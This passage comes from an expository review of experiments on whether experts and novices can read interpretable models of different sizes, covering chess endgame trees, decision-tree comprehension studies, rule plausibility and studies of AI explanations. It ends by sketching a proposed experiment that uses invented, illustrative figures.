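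The argument for setting the size limit by audience assumes that a model's terms match the expert's chunks, and in this tree they probably did not. But the case doesn't show that expertise was useless, because Michie doesn't say that any novice tried to read the tree, and the master may still have understood more of it than a novice would. The master may also have lacked model literacy.

It is also unclear why the structured trees were easier to read, if they were. They came in smaller parts, with names that chess players know, such as "skewer" and "stalemate". They were also linear, while the flat trees for the simpler endgame were not. Any of these differences might explain the result. Giving players the same nine trees with meaningless labels would be one way to separate them, but Shapiro did not do this. Later experiments on named concepts address the question more directly.

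Even the familiar names did not come from a master's existing understanding of the endgame. None of the chess books Shapiro consulted mentioned this endgame. Gordon, Schoppers and Shapiro, whom Shapiro describes as far from expert players, worked out the first hierarchy, and Kopec corrected it later. The final arrangement partly reflects Kopec's taste. Shapiro thought the delayed skewer probably belonged under the simple delays, but he kept it in the top tree because Kopec was happier with it there. By then Shapiro, who had known nothing about the endgame at the start, could discuss it with Kopec as an equal. So a hierarchy may help people who don't already have the right chunks, at least if they take part in building it.

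### A readable structure without the hierarchy

In 1995, Gaines returned to Shapiro's endgame with a different kind of model in *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*. The model starts with a default verdict, then lists exceptions, and then exceptions to the exceptions. Gaines first demonstrates it on one of Quinlan's smaller problems about a rook and a knight, which has 647 cases. The default verdict, that the knight's side is safe, covers 613 of them. The other 34 are losses, in which the rook attacks the king and the knight along one line and certain distances between the pieces meet an "either-or" condition. To express such a condition, a decision tree may have to repeat the same tests on several branches, while Gaines's format can state them once.

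For the pawn endgame, Gaines first used his program, Induct, to rebuild Shapiro's nine sub-problems in the new format and merged them into one structure. Then he gave Induct the 3,196 combinations without any hierarchy. The two results were very similar, with White winning by default and largely the same main exceptions. The version learned without a hierarchy left out three of the 36 attributes and handled 53 unusual cases differently. In that version, a delayed skewer also mattered only when the white king was not in check, a condition that Gaines thought the experts had probably intended.

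A program can learn something close to the expert-built structure without being told how to divide the problem, and the results may have been unreadable partly because of the tree format. But Gaines points out that the attributes still contained the experts' knowledge. One of them records whether the rook can renew the threat of a double attack. A program given only the squares of the four pieces would have had to learn such ideas itself.

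Gaines was less impressed than Shapiro with the nine original trees. He found them "fairly difficult to understand" separately and incomprehensible when combined. He considered his own merged structure relatively simple, even though he had removed the names of the sub-problems from its rules. If chess players agreed with him, the names would matter less than the arrangement of defaults and exceptions. But Gaines reports no test with players, so his view of readability has no firmer support than Shapiro's.

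## What happens when people with more and less knowledge read the same model?

Researchers after Shapiro and Gaines gave models to groups of people and recorded how quickly and accurately they answered questions. Some studies varied the size of the model, while others compared readers with different amounts of knowledge.

### Larger and smaller models

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) describe a 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson as probably the first experiment on how well people understand models of this kind. Allahyari and Lavesson showed students pairs of models (decision trees or rule sets) and asked which was easier to understand. The students generally found trees easier than rules. They also tended to find larger models harder, but Allahyari and Lavesson could establish this for only one of their two datasets.

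The students' prior knowledge of the subject may explain the exception. A short model can leave out something everyone knows is important, so a longer one that agrees with common sense may be easier to accept. The students were also giving opinions, and a person can find a model easy and still misread it.

In the same year, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues measured performance as well as opinion in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). Participants used tables, trees and rules to classify a case, check whether a statement was consistent with a model, and decide whether two models were equivalent. The results favoured tables in which each case matches exactly one row. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the results also support the view that larger models are harder to understand. But all the participants were business students who had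 never used any of these formats, so the experiment can't show whether experienced readers would have coped better with the larger models.

Piltaver and colleagues then ran a more detailed test with 69 researchers, staff and students from computing departments in Slovenia and Croatia, 52 of whom answered all 98 questions. The trees sorted animals into seven classes, such as mammals, birds and insects, using features such as feathers, fins and the number of legs. They had between 3 and 11 leaves, the end points where an animal is assigned to a class. A tree whose questions each have two possible answers has one fewer question than it has leaves, so a tree with ten leaves has nine questions, as many as the hospital score has terms.

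The participants had four kinds of problem to solve:

- **Classify:** find the class of an animal from a list of its features.
- **Explain:** say which features would have to change, and which would have to stay the same, for the tree to put the animal in a different class.
- **Validate:** check whether the tree agrees with a statement, such as that all amphibians have a backbone and do not breathe.
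- **Discover:** find the feature that makes a few members of a class unusual, such as birds that can't fly.

Except when the answer was near the top, people took longer with larger trees and found the questions harder, but they made few additional mistakes. The depth of the answer mattered more than the size of the tree. When people had to follow a branch further down to classify an animal, they took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons and rated the question significantly harder in 16. This supports Sokol and Vogt's point that a reader can ignore most of a large tree when one path leads to the answer. Total size mattered most in the discover task, where people had to look through the whole tree, much as an auditor does.

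Piltaver and colleagues also asked for opinions about whole trees. More than 90% of the participants found a tree with four leaves easier to understand than one with ten. When they rated 11 trees one at a time, the average difficulty rating rose almost in proportion to the number of leaves, with a correlation of 0.97. This suggests a steady rise in difficulty, rather than the jump one would expect at about seven terms if people could easily hold that many and no more. However, 11 averages are not many, and no tree had an average rating as bad as "difficult to comprehend", so there might still be a limit for larger trees.

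A count of leaves also ignores how often people need each of them. Piltaver and colleagues therefore proposed measures that give each leaf a weight. The simplest is

*c* = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*d*ₙ

where *n* is the number of leaves, *d* is the number of questions on the way to a leaf, and *w* is the weight of that leaf. If the weight is the share of cases that end there, *c* is the average number of questions per case. The top tree in Shapiro's pawn endgame has five questions, for example, but it settles about a tenth of the positions with the first and about a fifth with the second. The average for all 209,718 positions is 3.6.

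For someone who only classifies cases, this average may be a better basis for a size limit than the total number of terms. But it did not predict people's opinions of whole trees any better. The best weighted measure, which also allowed for questions with more than two answers, had a correlation of 0.94 with the ratings, slightly lower than that of the plain count of leaves.

Piltaver and colleagues chose animals as the subject because all their participants knew about them. People answer questions about a familiar subject better, and the researchers wanted to keep that effect out of their results. An experiment on model-size limits that vary with the audience would need to measure that effect.

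### Readers who know more about models

Piltaver and colleagues compared readers with different levels of model literacy. Of the people who finished, 19 had a doctorate in data mining, 26 were students who had taken at least an introductory course in it, and the remaining seven were other computing specialists with little or no experience of decision trees.

| Task | Data-mining experts correct | Students correct |
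|---|---|---|
| Classify | 99% | about 97% |
| Explain | 96% | 83% |
| Validate | same as students | same as experts |
| Discover | 89% | 64% |

The experts led the students by two points when readers only had to follow one path and by 25 points when they had to search the whole tree. The students made roughly three to four times as many mistakes as the experts in all three tasks where the groups differed, so the wider gap could simply reflect harder questions, which give everyone more chances to go wrong. It doesn't necessarily show that experience helps most when there is more to take in.

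The results for the two groups also combine trees of all sizes, so it is impossible to tell whether the experts lost less accuracy than the students as the trees grew. The experts were also further along in their education, so some of their lead may have had nothing to do with trees.

People who know more about models do not always answer questions about them more accurately. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists explore a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Participants could use SHAP, a popular tool that estimates how much each feature raised or lowered a prediction. They then answered ten multiple-choice questions about the model. The novices got 80.9% right on average and the experts 74.2%.

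The groups' average scores differed by less than one question out of ten, which could easily be chance in groups this small. Scores varied widely within each group, with a standard deviation of about 17 points, so the standard error of the difference is about seven points, slightly more than the difference. These results suggest only that the experts had no large advantage.

Naqvi and colleagues think the novices did well because they studied the charts more closely. The novices spent 12.1% of the session on the tutorial, compared with 8.7% for the experts, and went back to the same charts several times. The experts read the tutorial, looked at one example of each kind of chart and skimmed the rest. They relied more on their own ideas about the data. Several of them blamed SHAP for problems with the data or the model, and only two correctly told these apart.

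The two groups also wanted different amounts of detail. The experts preferred dense charts and tables that let them compare many cases or see how several features worked together, and they distrusted the simple bar charts, which one expert called "too simplistic". The novices liked the bar charts and described the dense ones as cluttered, noisy or confusing. Naqvi and colleagues report one quiz score for each group, not one for each kind of chart, so the scores don't show that the experts understood the dense charts better than the novices understood the simple ones. A designer who used these results to justify giving experts more terms would therefore be relying on the experts' preferences.

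The experts may also not have been very expert. All the participants were between 21 and 30. Naqvi and colleagues grouped them by their scores on a test of AI literacy and adjusted the groups in a few cases after an interview. They had to discard their whole first round of recruits because most had scored highly online but knew much less when interviewed, and were using generative AI during the study. Setting a size limit by testing readers online would run into the same problem.

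Model literacy can also give people confidence in the wrong thing. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) showed three robots to people with and without a background in AI. The robots took the same steps across dangerous terrain to fetch food, but one gave reasons for its actions in ordinary language, another only described them, and the third displayed the numbers it used to choose each action. Both groups trusted the numbers too much, and the people with a background in AI were more prone to this. A data scientist might similarly trust the hospital score's points because they are exact, even when they are wrong.

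### Readers who know more about the subject

Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, had the same people read material from a familiar subject and an unfamiliar one. This isolates domain expertise better than comparing doctors with patients, since those two groups also differ in education, age and experience of reading scores.

The 96 participants were native English speakers in the United States, Britain and Ireland. Each saw handwritten numerals that a neural network had tried to identify. Half were ordinary numerals, such as 3 and 5, which the participants had read since childhood. The other half came from the Kannada script, used in southern India. Ford and Keane matched the two sets for how much the handwriting varied from the standard form. Before each set, they showed participants the standard form of every numeral with its label, so nobody had to guess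 what the Kannada numerals meant.

For each image, participants saw the network's answer and, as an explanation, three similar images from its training data. The network's answers were correct for 12 images in each set and wrong for nine. Participants rated how far they agreed with each answer, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and how helpful they found the explanation.

| | Familiar numerals | Kannada numerals |
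|---|---|---|
| Agreement with correct answers | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Agreement with wrong answers | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Correct answers recognised as correct | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong answers recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Time spent on a correct answer | 11.5 seconds | 13.3 seconds |
| Time spent on a wrong answer | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |

Lack of knowledge made people slightly worse at recognising correct answers and much worse at recognising mistakes. The change in the gap between their ratings of correct and wrong answers was a large effect (partial eta squared = 0.77), accounting for about three-quarters of the variation left once the other effects are set aside.

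The 43% appears to leave out neutral ratings, since 96 people judging 12 correct answers each should produce 1,152 ratings, and Ford and Keane counted only 1,097 for the Kannada numerals. If so, when people were not neutral about a wrong Kannada answer, they accepted it more often than they rejected it. They did not seem to realise how many errors they were missing, since they spent no longer on these answers than on wrong answers about familiar numerals, and their trust in the system did not differ between the two sets.

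Showing participants less material would probably not have closed this gap. They considered one image, one answer and three examples each time, but recognised far more of the mistakes when the numerals were familiar. They did not know how far a Kannada numeral can vary before it becomes a different numeral. A patient who reads the hospital score may have the same kind of problem. He could take in a version with only four findings and still not know whether 2 points for creatinine is reasonable.

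Ford and Keane conclude that the examples did not help people find mistakes in the unfamiliar Kannada script. The experiment can't establish this, because everyone saw the examples. In an earlier study by Kenny and colleagues, which used only familiar numerals, people considered the network's mistakes less serious if they saw such examples. So the examples might even have made the Kannada mistakes easier to accept.

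People read numerals largely by recognising shapes, which they do almost automatically. A doctor who audits a score also has to reason about causes. The experiment is therefore better evidence about medical scans, which are also images, than about lists of terms.

Experiments with other kinds of material have mostly measured trust. Ford and Keane describe one by Nourani, King and Ragan, in which domain experts trusted a system more if they saw it get things right at the start. The order did not affect novices, but they overestimated the system's accuracy even after seeing several mistakes. In another, by Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf, explanations increased trust among domain experts but not among other people. Neither result shows who understood the system better, since a person can trust a bad model or distrust a good one.

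An experiment by Dikmen and Burns comes closer to the idea of printing the specialist's knowledge on the page. All the participants were novice investors with help from an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Those who also received a note on why each factor matters to an investment made fewer risky investments than the others, sometimes against the assistant's advice, and trusted the assistant less. A strict cap that counted every line of text would have ruled out the notes that helped these novices.

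Other findings seem to conflict on who benefits from explanations. Naqvi and colleagues cite evidence that explanations work better for people with relevant background knowledge, and also evidence that they often help only people who are unfamiliar with the task. Both could be true, because a reader needs some knowledge to understand an explanation, but one who knows enough to decide alone may not need it. They also cite work in which seeing more of a model sometimes made people worse at spotting errors, because they had too much to take in. Subject knowledge and a short model might therefore both help an auditor, for different reasons.

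What experts want to read may depend on why they are reading. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) report in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* that people with more domain knowledge rely less on explanations of single decisions, because they can often decide from the raw data. They care more about how the model works overall. If so, domain experts are the most likely to look at the whole model, and the number of terms matters more to them than to someone who only wants to check one result.

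### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies gave models of different sizes to people who knew different amounts about the subject. Piltaver and colleagues varied the size but chose a subject that everyone knew. Ford and Keane varied how well people knew the subject but showed the same amount of material each time. To test whether the size limit should depend on the audience, researchers would have to vary both in one experiment.

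Researchers could ask intensive-care doctors and bank loan officers to each read both medical scores and loan scores with 9, 18 and 27 terms. The doctors would be experts on the medical scores and novices on the loan scores, and the loan officers the reverse. If the doctors did better with both kinds of score, the reason would be general ability or model literacy. If domain expertise helped, each profession would have an advantage in its own field.

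The main questions should be ones that anybody can answer from the sheet. For the hospital score, readers could work out the smallest number of findings that can bring the doctor to the bedside, which is three, because no finding scores more than 2 and the threshold is 5. A second set of questions could ask each profession to find deliberate mistakes in scores from its own field. A loan officer can't be expected to know that 5 points is too many for potassium, so if he missed that mistake, we couldn't tell whether the score's length was the reason. Some scores should contain no mistakes, so that readers don't get credit for being suspicious of everything.

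The invented figures below show three results that the main questions could give for the medical scores.

| Possible result | Doctors, 9 terms | Doctors, 27 terms | Loan officers, 9 terms | Loan officers, 27 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length harms both groups equally | 90% | 70% | 75% | 55% |
| Length harms doctors less | 90% | 85% | 75% | 45% |
| Length harms nobody | 90% | 90% | 75% | 75% |

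Suppose the hospital wants readers to answer at least 70% of the questions correctly. If length harmed both groups equally, doctors could have 27 terms, but loan officers would fall below 70% at about 14 terms if their accuracy declined steadily. The two groups would then need different limits, even though each extra term lowered their accuracy by the same amount, because the doctors started from a higher level. If length harmed neither group, there would be no reason for a limit in this range, and the way to address the loan officers' lower scores would be to explain the terms better.

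The working-memory argument predicts that length harms doctors less, because they can fit several terms into one chunk. But doctors might also do better with long medical scores because they read words like "creatinine" faster. To separate these explanations, researchers could write two versions of each long score, similar to Chase and Simon's use of real and random chess positions. In one version, the terms would fall into groups that doctors know, such as the signs of a failing kidney. In the other, the terms would be just as familiar individually but would not form such groups. If the doctors' advantage with long scores shrank sharply in the second version, that would support the chunking explanation.

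Studies should measure model literacy separately from knowledge of the subject. Ziadeh and Knoche want studies to report participants' knowledge of the subject, of AI and of data analysis separately. The doctors and the loan officers may have used equally large numbers of scores, perhaps hundreds, but of different kinds, so a short test beforehand could check how well each person understands weights and thresholds. Practice would also help. Piltaver and colleagues made everyone answer a test question correctly before each task, which kept people from failing only because they had misunderstood the instructions.

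The experiment would also need enough experts. In a simple version with two professions and two lengths, if each person read only one score, the estimate of how much more length worsens one group's results than the other's would be twice as uncertain as the estimate of the average difference between the groups, so researchers would need four times as many people to make it equally precise. It would be more practical for each person to read scores of every length, in varying order, as the participants did with trees in the study by Piltaver and colleagues. Researchers could then compare each person's results with long and short scores.

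Current research standards may discourage this kind of comparison. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies in which people judged explanations from medical AI. It excludes 18 others because the participants had no relevant knowledge for the task, such as people without medical training who judged predictions of breast cancer. That makes sense for a review of whether explanations work for their intended users. But the same rule would exclude the loan officers who read the medical scores, and without them nobody could tell how much the doctors' knowledge had helped.

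## Do experts want more terms or fewer?

Some doctors have wanted more terms. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) describes a 1993 report by Igor Kononenko, whose medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short. They preferred the output of a naive Bayes classifier, which gives every finding a weight and adds the weights up. This output showed them all the findings for a patient, sorted into those that supported a diagnosis and those that counted against it.

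The weight of a finding is a logarithm:

weight = log₂ (share of patients with the finding who have the diagnosis ÷ share of all patients who have it)

Suppose 20% of the patients on a ward get worse overnight. The share is 40% among those with high lactate and 10% among those with normal urine output. High lactate then has a weight of log₂(40 ÷ 20) = 1, and normal urine output has a weight of log₂(10 ÷ 20) = −1. In a patient with both, the two findings roughly cancel out. A decision tree might classify that patient using only lactate and one other finding, without using urine output. A doctor who had nine results would then read an explanation that mentioned two of them, and might wonder why the rest were missing.

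This is only weak evidence for a larger term budget. Kononenko's doctors were comparing explanations of single cases, and someone who wants a model to use all of a patient's results may not want to audit a longer model. The explanations also differed in form as well as length, and doctors may find weighing evidence for and against a diagnosis more natural than following an if-then rule. The longer explanation wasn't necessarily sounder, either, because the naive classifier treats findings as unrelated and can count two signs of the same failing circulation as separate evidence.

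Gamberger and Lavrač used short rules to identify groups of people at risk of coronary heart disease, and listed "supporting factors" beside each rule. These were findings that the rule did not use but that differed greatly between people with and without the disease. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, medical experts found the rules more plausible with these factors. So a model can stay within a tight size limit and still satisfy experts who want more evidence, although they then have more to read.

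Experts also care about the content of a model's terms. Pazzani and colleagues found that experts were more willing to accept rules that respect monotonicity, which means that an increase in a given input always pushes the verdict the same way. A score that gave fewer points for very high creatinine than for slightly high creatinine would break this principle, and a doctor might reject it however many or few terms it had.

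### Applying a model and believing it

Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish comprehensibility from plausibility, which people often combine under the word "interpretable". One model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. For example, a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered days is comprehensible but implausible.

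Kononenko's doctors probably had no trouble following a short tree, but they objected that it was not convincing. Piltaver and colleagues mainly tested whether people could use a tree correctly and how long they took. Both results can be right, because adding terms may make a model harder to apply but easier to believe. Designers usually justify a limit on terms by saying it makes a model easier to understand, so the doctors' complaint doesn't show that the limit failed at its purpose.

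Longer rules may be more convincing because they describe a thing as well as identify it. "An animal with a trunk is an elephant" is enough to pick out the elephants in a zoo. But someone who had never seen an elephant would learn more from a rule that also mentioned its size, weight, grey skin, tusks and big ears. Fürnkranz and colleagues call the first kind of rule discriminative and the second characteristic.

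Fürnkranz and colleagues compare two lists of rules for recognising poisonous mushrooms. The first has 11 rules with a total of 13 conditions, and most of its rules have a single condition, such as a foul smell. The second has seven rules but 35 conditions. Its first rule requires a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruising, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring. Each list covers all 3,916 poisonous mushrooms in the data and no edible ones. A limit on conditions would favour the first list, and a limit on rules would favour the second. Fürnkranz and colleagues think the longer rules look more convincing, but this is their own impression.

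Plausibility can mislead an auditor. A long list of sensible findings may reassure her even if one of the weights is wrong, and a short rule that looks odd may be correct. So an expert's preference for a fuller model doesn't prove that she would find more of its mistakes.

### What people preferred when they were not experts

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether people find shorter rules more plausible. They recruited workers in the United States, Britain and Canada through a crowdsourcing website and paid them seven US cents per judgment. For each judgment, a worker saw two rules that covered a similar number of cases, usually one short and one long, and said which was more plausible and how strongly. The five experiments collected 2,958 judgments from 390 people, including 1,002 judgments in the main test of length.

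In the table below, a positive correlation means that people tended to prefer the longer rule. The last column shows the results from when Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the test with other workers, after checking that these workers understood "and".

| Subject of the rules | Pairs of rules | Judgments in main test | Correlation in main test | Correlation after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
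| Poisonous mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | not reported |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | not reported |

People preferred longer rules for mushrooms and cities, while the figures for traffic and films were too close to zero to show a preference either way. The strongest result rests on 250 judgments, all about the same ten pairs of rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues treated each judgment as separate evidence, but something peculiar to a few pairs could have influenced many of the answers, so the result is less secure than 250 judgments might suggest.

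Part of the preference for longer rules came from misreading "and". In a rule, each "and" narrows the set of cases, since a mushroom must meet every condition. In ordinary speech it can widen the set, as when somebody invites "friends and colleagues" to a party. A worker who read the rules that way would think a longer rule covered more cases. To test this, Fürnkranz and colleagues added questions to the entry quiz in which one rule had conditions that could not all be true, and workers had to prefer the other rule. The share who failed the quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and weakened for mushrooms. The harder quiz may also have kept out careless workers, so the change may not be entirely due to how workers read "and".

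Subject knowledge would not necessarily prevent this mistake. A doctor who has rarely seen a formal rule might also take "and" to mean "as well as". A designer could fix this gap in model literacy with one sentence of instruction, without changing the number of terms.

Another experiment gave a second reason to be cautious about a preference for long rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues told some workers how many films each rule matched and how often it was right. One rule, which predicted that English-language films would get bad ratings, matched 995 films and was right 52% of the time. A longer version, limited to films from 2010, matched only 55 and was right 53% of the time. With so few films, the second percentage has a standard error of nearly seven points, so the extra condition may have added nothing. But across all the pairs of rules, workers preferred rules with a higher success rate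 (a correlation of 0.24) and paid little attention to how many films each rule matched (−0.08). Long rules often have a higher success rate on a smaller sample, which can make them seem better than they are.

Fürnkranz and colleagues asked separate groups of workers how relevant individual conditions were. For rules about cities, people tended to find the rule with the single most relevant condition more plausible, with a correlation of 0.31. If people judge rules this way, a longer rule has an advantage because it has more chances to include a condition they recognise as important.

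These results cannot show what experts want, because Fürnkranz and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that the workers could understand but not judge reliably. They list the absence of experts as a limitation. A mycologist, who knows which features separate poisonous mushrooms from edible ones, might like a long rule because she sees how its conditions fit together, or dislike it because she sees that half of them are irrelevant. The closest evidence on familiarity comes from a study by Allahyari and Lavesson. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, students in that study preferred larger models only for the subject they were expected to know.

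### Experts who decide on the gist

Psychologists who study medical decisions have reason to expect the opposite preference. According to fuzzy-trace theory, people store information both verbatim, as exact words or numbers, and as gist, a simple statement of what the information means for them. When they decide, people use the least precise version that still distinguishes their options, and experts do this more than novices.

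*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, applies the theory to models. In one example, a model advises a doctor on antibiotics for a throat infection and estimates a 5% to 10% chance that the infection is bacterial. A full explanation would list the weights of ten symptoms, including fever, cough and swollen tonsils, and show how they add up to that figure. The gist is that antibiotics will almost certainly not help this patient, may have unpleasant side effects, and can harm other people by encouraging resistance.

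The gist can lead to a different decision than the model. An expert who knew that the patient was especially vulnerable to bacteria might prescribe antibiotics anyway, reasoning that it is better to be safe than sorry. Broniatowski cites studies of physicians who treated very sick patients in this way. They sorted the risks into simple categories, such as a small chance too serious to ignore, rather than weighing exact probabilities. He also cites evidence that experienced physicians can choose the right treatment even when they get the probabilities wrong.

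The physician studies examine how doctors decide on treatment, not how many terms they want in a model, so they don't show that a short model suits experts best, even if experts need only the gist. The intensive-care specialist may disregard potassium for one patient and pay close attention to it for the next. If the designers delete potassium from the score, they decide for her to disregard it for every patient.

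Gist also differs from the chunks that chess masters use. A master who recognises a castled king can put each piece of the group back on its square. A doctor who has taken in the gist of the hospital score may remember that the patient's circulation is failing but not which findings led to that conclusion. If experts mostly chunk a model, they can take in a longer one and keep its details, but if they mostly read for gist, they may get through a longer one easily and still forget most of it. Researchers could find out which they do by having specialists read a score, hiding it, and asking them what it meant and what it contained.

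An auditor needs the details because the gist can hide an error. "Kidney trouble raises the risk" is a fair gist of the hospital score whether potassium scores 1 or, by mistake, 5. But the gist can also reveal an error. Broniatowski imagines several programs that detect malicious accounts on a website, one of which has perfect precision, meaning that every account it flags is malicious. A beginner would pick that program as the best, while an experienced modeller would find perfect precision implausible and suspect a fault. Her advantage comes from model literacy, and she would still have it if the table contained many more numbers.

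Broniatowski concludes that readers with different kinds of knowledge need different descriptions of a model. Developers can use a detailed account of how it works but may not see what it means for the people it affects. He expects domain experts without technical training to find such an account confusing and to prefer a simple description in terms they already use. This seems to conflict with Ziadeh and Knoche's finding that people with more domain knowledge care more about how a model works overall. One way to reconcile the two is to describe the whole model to domain experts in clinical language, without the algebra.

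Time pressure is another reason to keep models short, even for experts. A doctor at a bedside has to collect each finding before adding up the points, and some findings, such as lactate, require a blood test. A score with four findings is quicker to use than one with nine, however well she understands them. Doctors' use of short scores at the bedside is therefore poor evidence of how many terms they can take in. If a computer filled in the findings, there would be much less reason to keep the score short, although the doctor would still have only a few moments to check the result.

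### When guidance stops helping

Experts may also need less help with each term. Research on teaching has found an expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps novices can fail to help, or even harm, people who know more. The usual explanation is that these people spend effort reading guidance that repeats what they already know and matching it to their own knowledge.

Most studies of the effect compare people who already differ in knowledge, and who may also differ in ability or interest. One experiment avoided this problem by creating the difference in knowledge, using 93 students randomly divided into four groups. All of them read an introductory text on statistical methods, but two groups, the "experts", received a version with extra examples and illustrations that made it easier to understand. The students then used a computer program that fitted models to data, such as the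 relationship between drinking coffee and performance. One group of "experts" and one group of novices also received explanations of the program's results, for example that a regression coefficient is the amount by which the prediction rises when the input rises by one.

Afterwards the students answered retention questions about what they had seen, such as which method had worked best for coffee and alertness, and transfer questions that required them to use what they had learned. In one transfer question, a linear model had a coefficient of 4.56 for cups of coffee, and a person scored 70 after one cup. The students had to say whether they could predict the score after two cups (74.56).

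The researchers found the expertise reversal effect on the transfer questions, where the value of the explanations depended on which introduction the students had read, but not on the retention questions. The experiment is unusually relevant here because the explanations were about how to read a model. But the "experts" were students who had just gained some model literacy from a better introduction. A specialist with 20 years on the wards knows far more than they did, but about medicine rather than models.

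The effect has much broader support than this one experiment. A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod combined 176 results from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants, according to *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, a Learning and the Brain article for teachers. The article also suggests that motivation may play a part. A novice studying the Spanish Civil War may feel more competent with a supportive teacher, while an expert may feel that the same support takes away her freedom. If so, designers might avoid some of the harm by letting experts decide whether to open the explanations.

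However, the effect concerns guidance, and a term in a model is not guidance. The last line of the hospital score could appear in two ways:

- **For the specialist:** High potassium, 1 point.
- **For the patient:** High potassium, 1 point. Healthy kidneys remove potassium from the blood, so a high level can mean that they are failing.

Both versions contain one term. The expertise reversal effect is a reason to remove the second sentence for the specialist, but not the line itself. Without the notes, a specialist's score with 18 terms could take up less space than a patient's score with nine. The specialist might want more terms with less explanation of each, while the patient wants fewer terms with more explanation. The effect concerns how much help to give with each term, so it doesn't justify a smaller budget of terms for experts.

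### Tests with AI explanations

A few recent experiments have tested for a similar pattern in explanations from AI systems. The clearest support comes from *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), in which people judged whether a language model's answers were correct. For each question, participants said whether they knew the answer at once, might be able to work it out, or could not solve it. Those who knew the answer were most accurate when they saw only the model's solution. Those who could not solve the problem did much better with explanations, such as a summary of the model's reasoning or its full text.

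The same person could know the answer to one question but not another, so a general difference between experts and novices is less likely to explain the pattern. But the researchers had chosen participants who were not experts across the questions, and the participants rated their own knowledge. Knowing the answer also makes it easy to check a solution without help. An auditor rarely has that advantage, because no reference gives the right number of points for potassium.

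An experiment by Paleja and colleagues, in which people played the building game Minecraft with an AI assistant, came closer to testing the size of a model. Novices did better when the assistant reported what it was doing, but not when they saw its full decision tree. Experts did worse with explanations. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) recount this result in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* and suggest that the explanations overloaded the experts and disrupted their play. Players had to keep acting while they read, so the result is better evidence about explanations read under time pressure than about models that a specialist has time to study. Participants also gave higher ratings to assistants that explained themselves, whether or not the explanations had helped, which is a reason not to rely on experts' preferences alone.

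In their own test, Fernandes and Sardinha found that messages from an AI partner about its current task had no significant effect on performance. The 38 participants played a cooking game with the AI and received written messages, spoken messages, or none. Most were experienced gamers, so the experiment could hardly show whether novices would have gained more. A sample this small could also have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

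*AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports another null result. Experienced tutors and people who had never tutored judged whether a tutor had praised a student well, with advice from an AI system. Explaining the advice, either in writing or by highlighting parts of the text, did not significantly change how well people did, and it slowed them down. People without tutoring experience tended to follow the advice and did better as a result, because the system was usually right, while the experienced tutors often overruled it when it was correct. Domain experts may therefore benefit less from a good model than novices do, however long its explanations are.

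Doctors took part in only one of these experiments. In *Can Less Be More?* (2025), de Vries, Franke and Schrills asked 11 physicians and 10 medical students to diagnose and treat forearm fractures in children. One version of their system recommended a single option and gave reasons for it, while the other let users test their own ideas and gave feedback on them. Some of the advice was deliberately wrong. The researchers found no significant difference between physicians and students in how the two versions affected them.

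De Vries and colleagues say their study had too few participants to detect the effects they were looking for. On the cases with wrong advice, they measured a medium-sized difference between the groups (*d* = 0.57, *p* = 0.21), which could easily be due to chance. They would have needed about 50 people in each group to detect a true difference of that size four times out of five. Even a larger study of this design would not have settled whether experts want more terms, because the two versions differed in how much of the decision the system made.

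Experts in another study seemed to want more detail than novices did. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), novices rated a system's explanations more favourably than experts did, although the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (*p* = 0.082). Novices valued reassurance, while experts were more likely to complain that the explanations were incomplete. An expert with this complaint may want more terms, showing more of the features the model used, but may instead want to know how the program calculated the importance of those already shown.

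## Does naming groups of terms make a larger model easier to follow?

A designer can try to fit more terms into a model by grouping them and naming each group, as Shapiro did with his chess trees. This creates named intermediate concepts, which are labels defined inside the model that each stand for a combination of its inputs. For instance, the hospital score could define "failing circulation" as any two of low blood pressure, fast heart rate and high lactate, and award points for it. If the name works as a chunk, the reader has one thing to keep in mind instead of three. But the reader has to learn the definition, which takes up an extra line on the page.

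### Rules about aliens

Lage and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested whether such names help. They wrote rules about aliens to keep readers from relying on what they already knew. A machine learning system had supposedly worked out which foods each alien liked in different situations or, in another version of the experiment, which medicines suited each alien's symptoms. Every question concerned a different alien, to discourage people from applying what they had learned from earlier ones. A list on the screen gave the members of each category, such as bagels, rice and pasta for grains.

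Each line of the rules gave conditions and the foods or medicines that followed from them. People had to choose something that would satisfy the alien, check a recommendation, or say whether changing one observation would change the answer.

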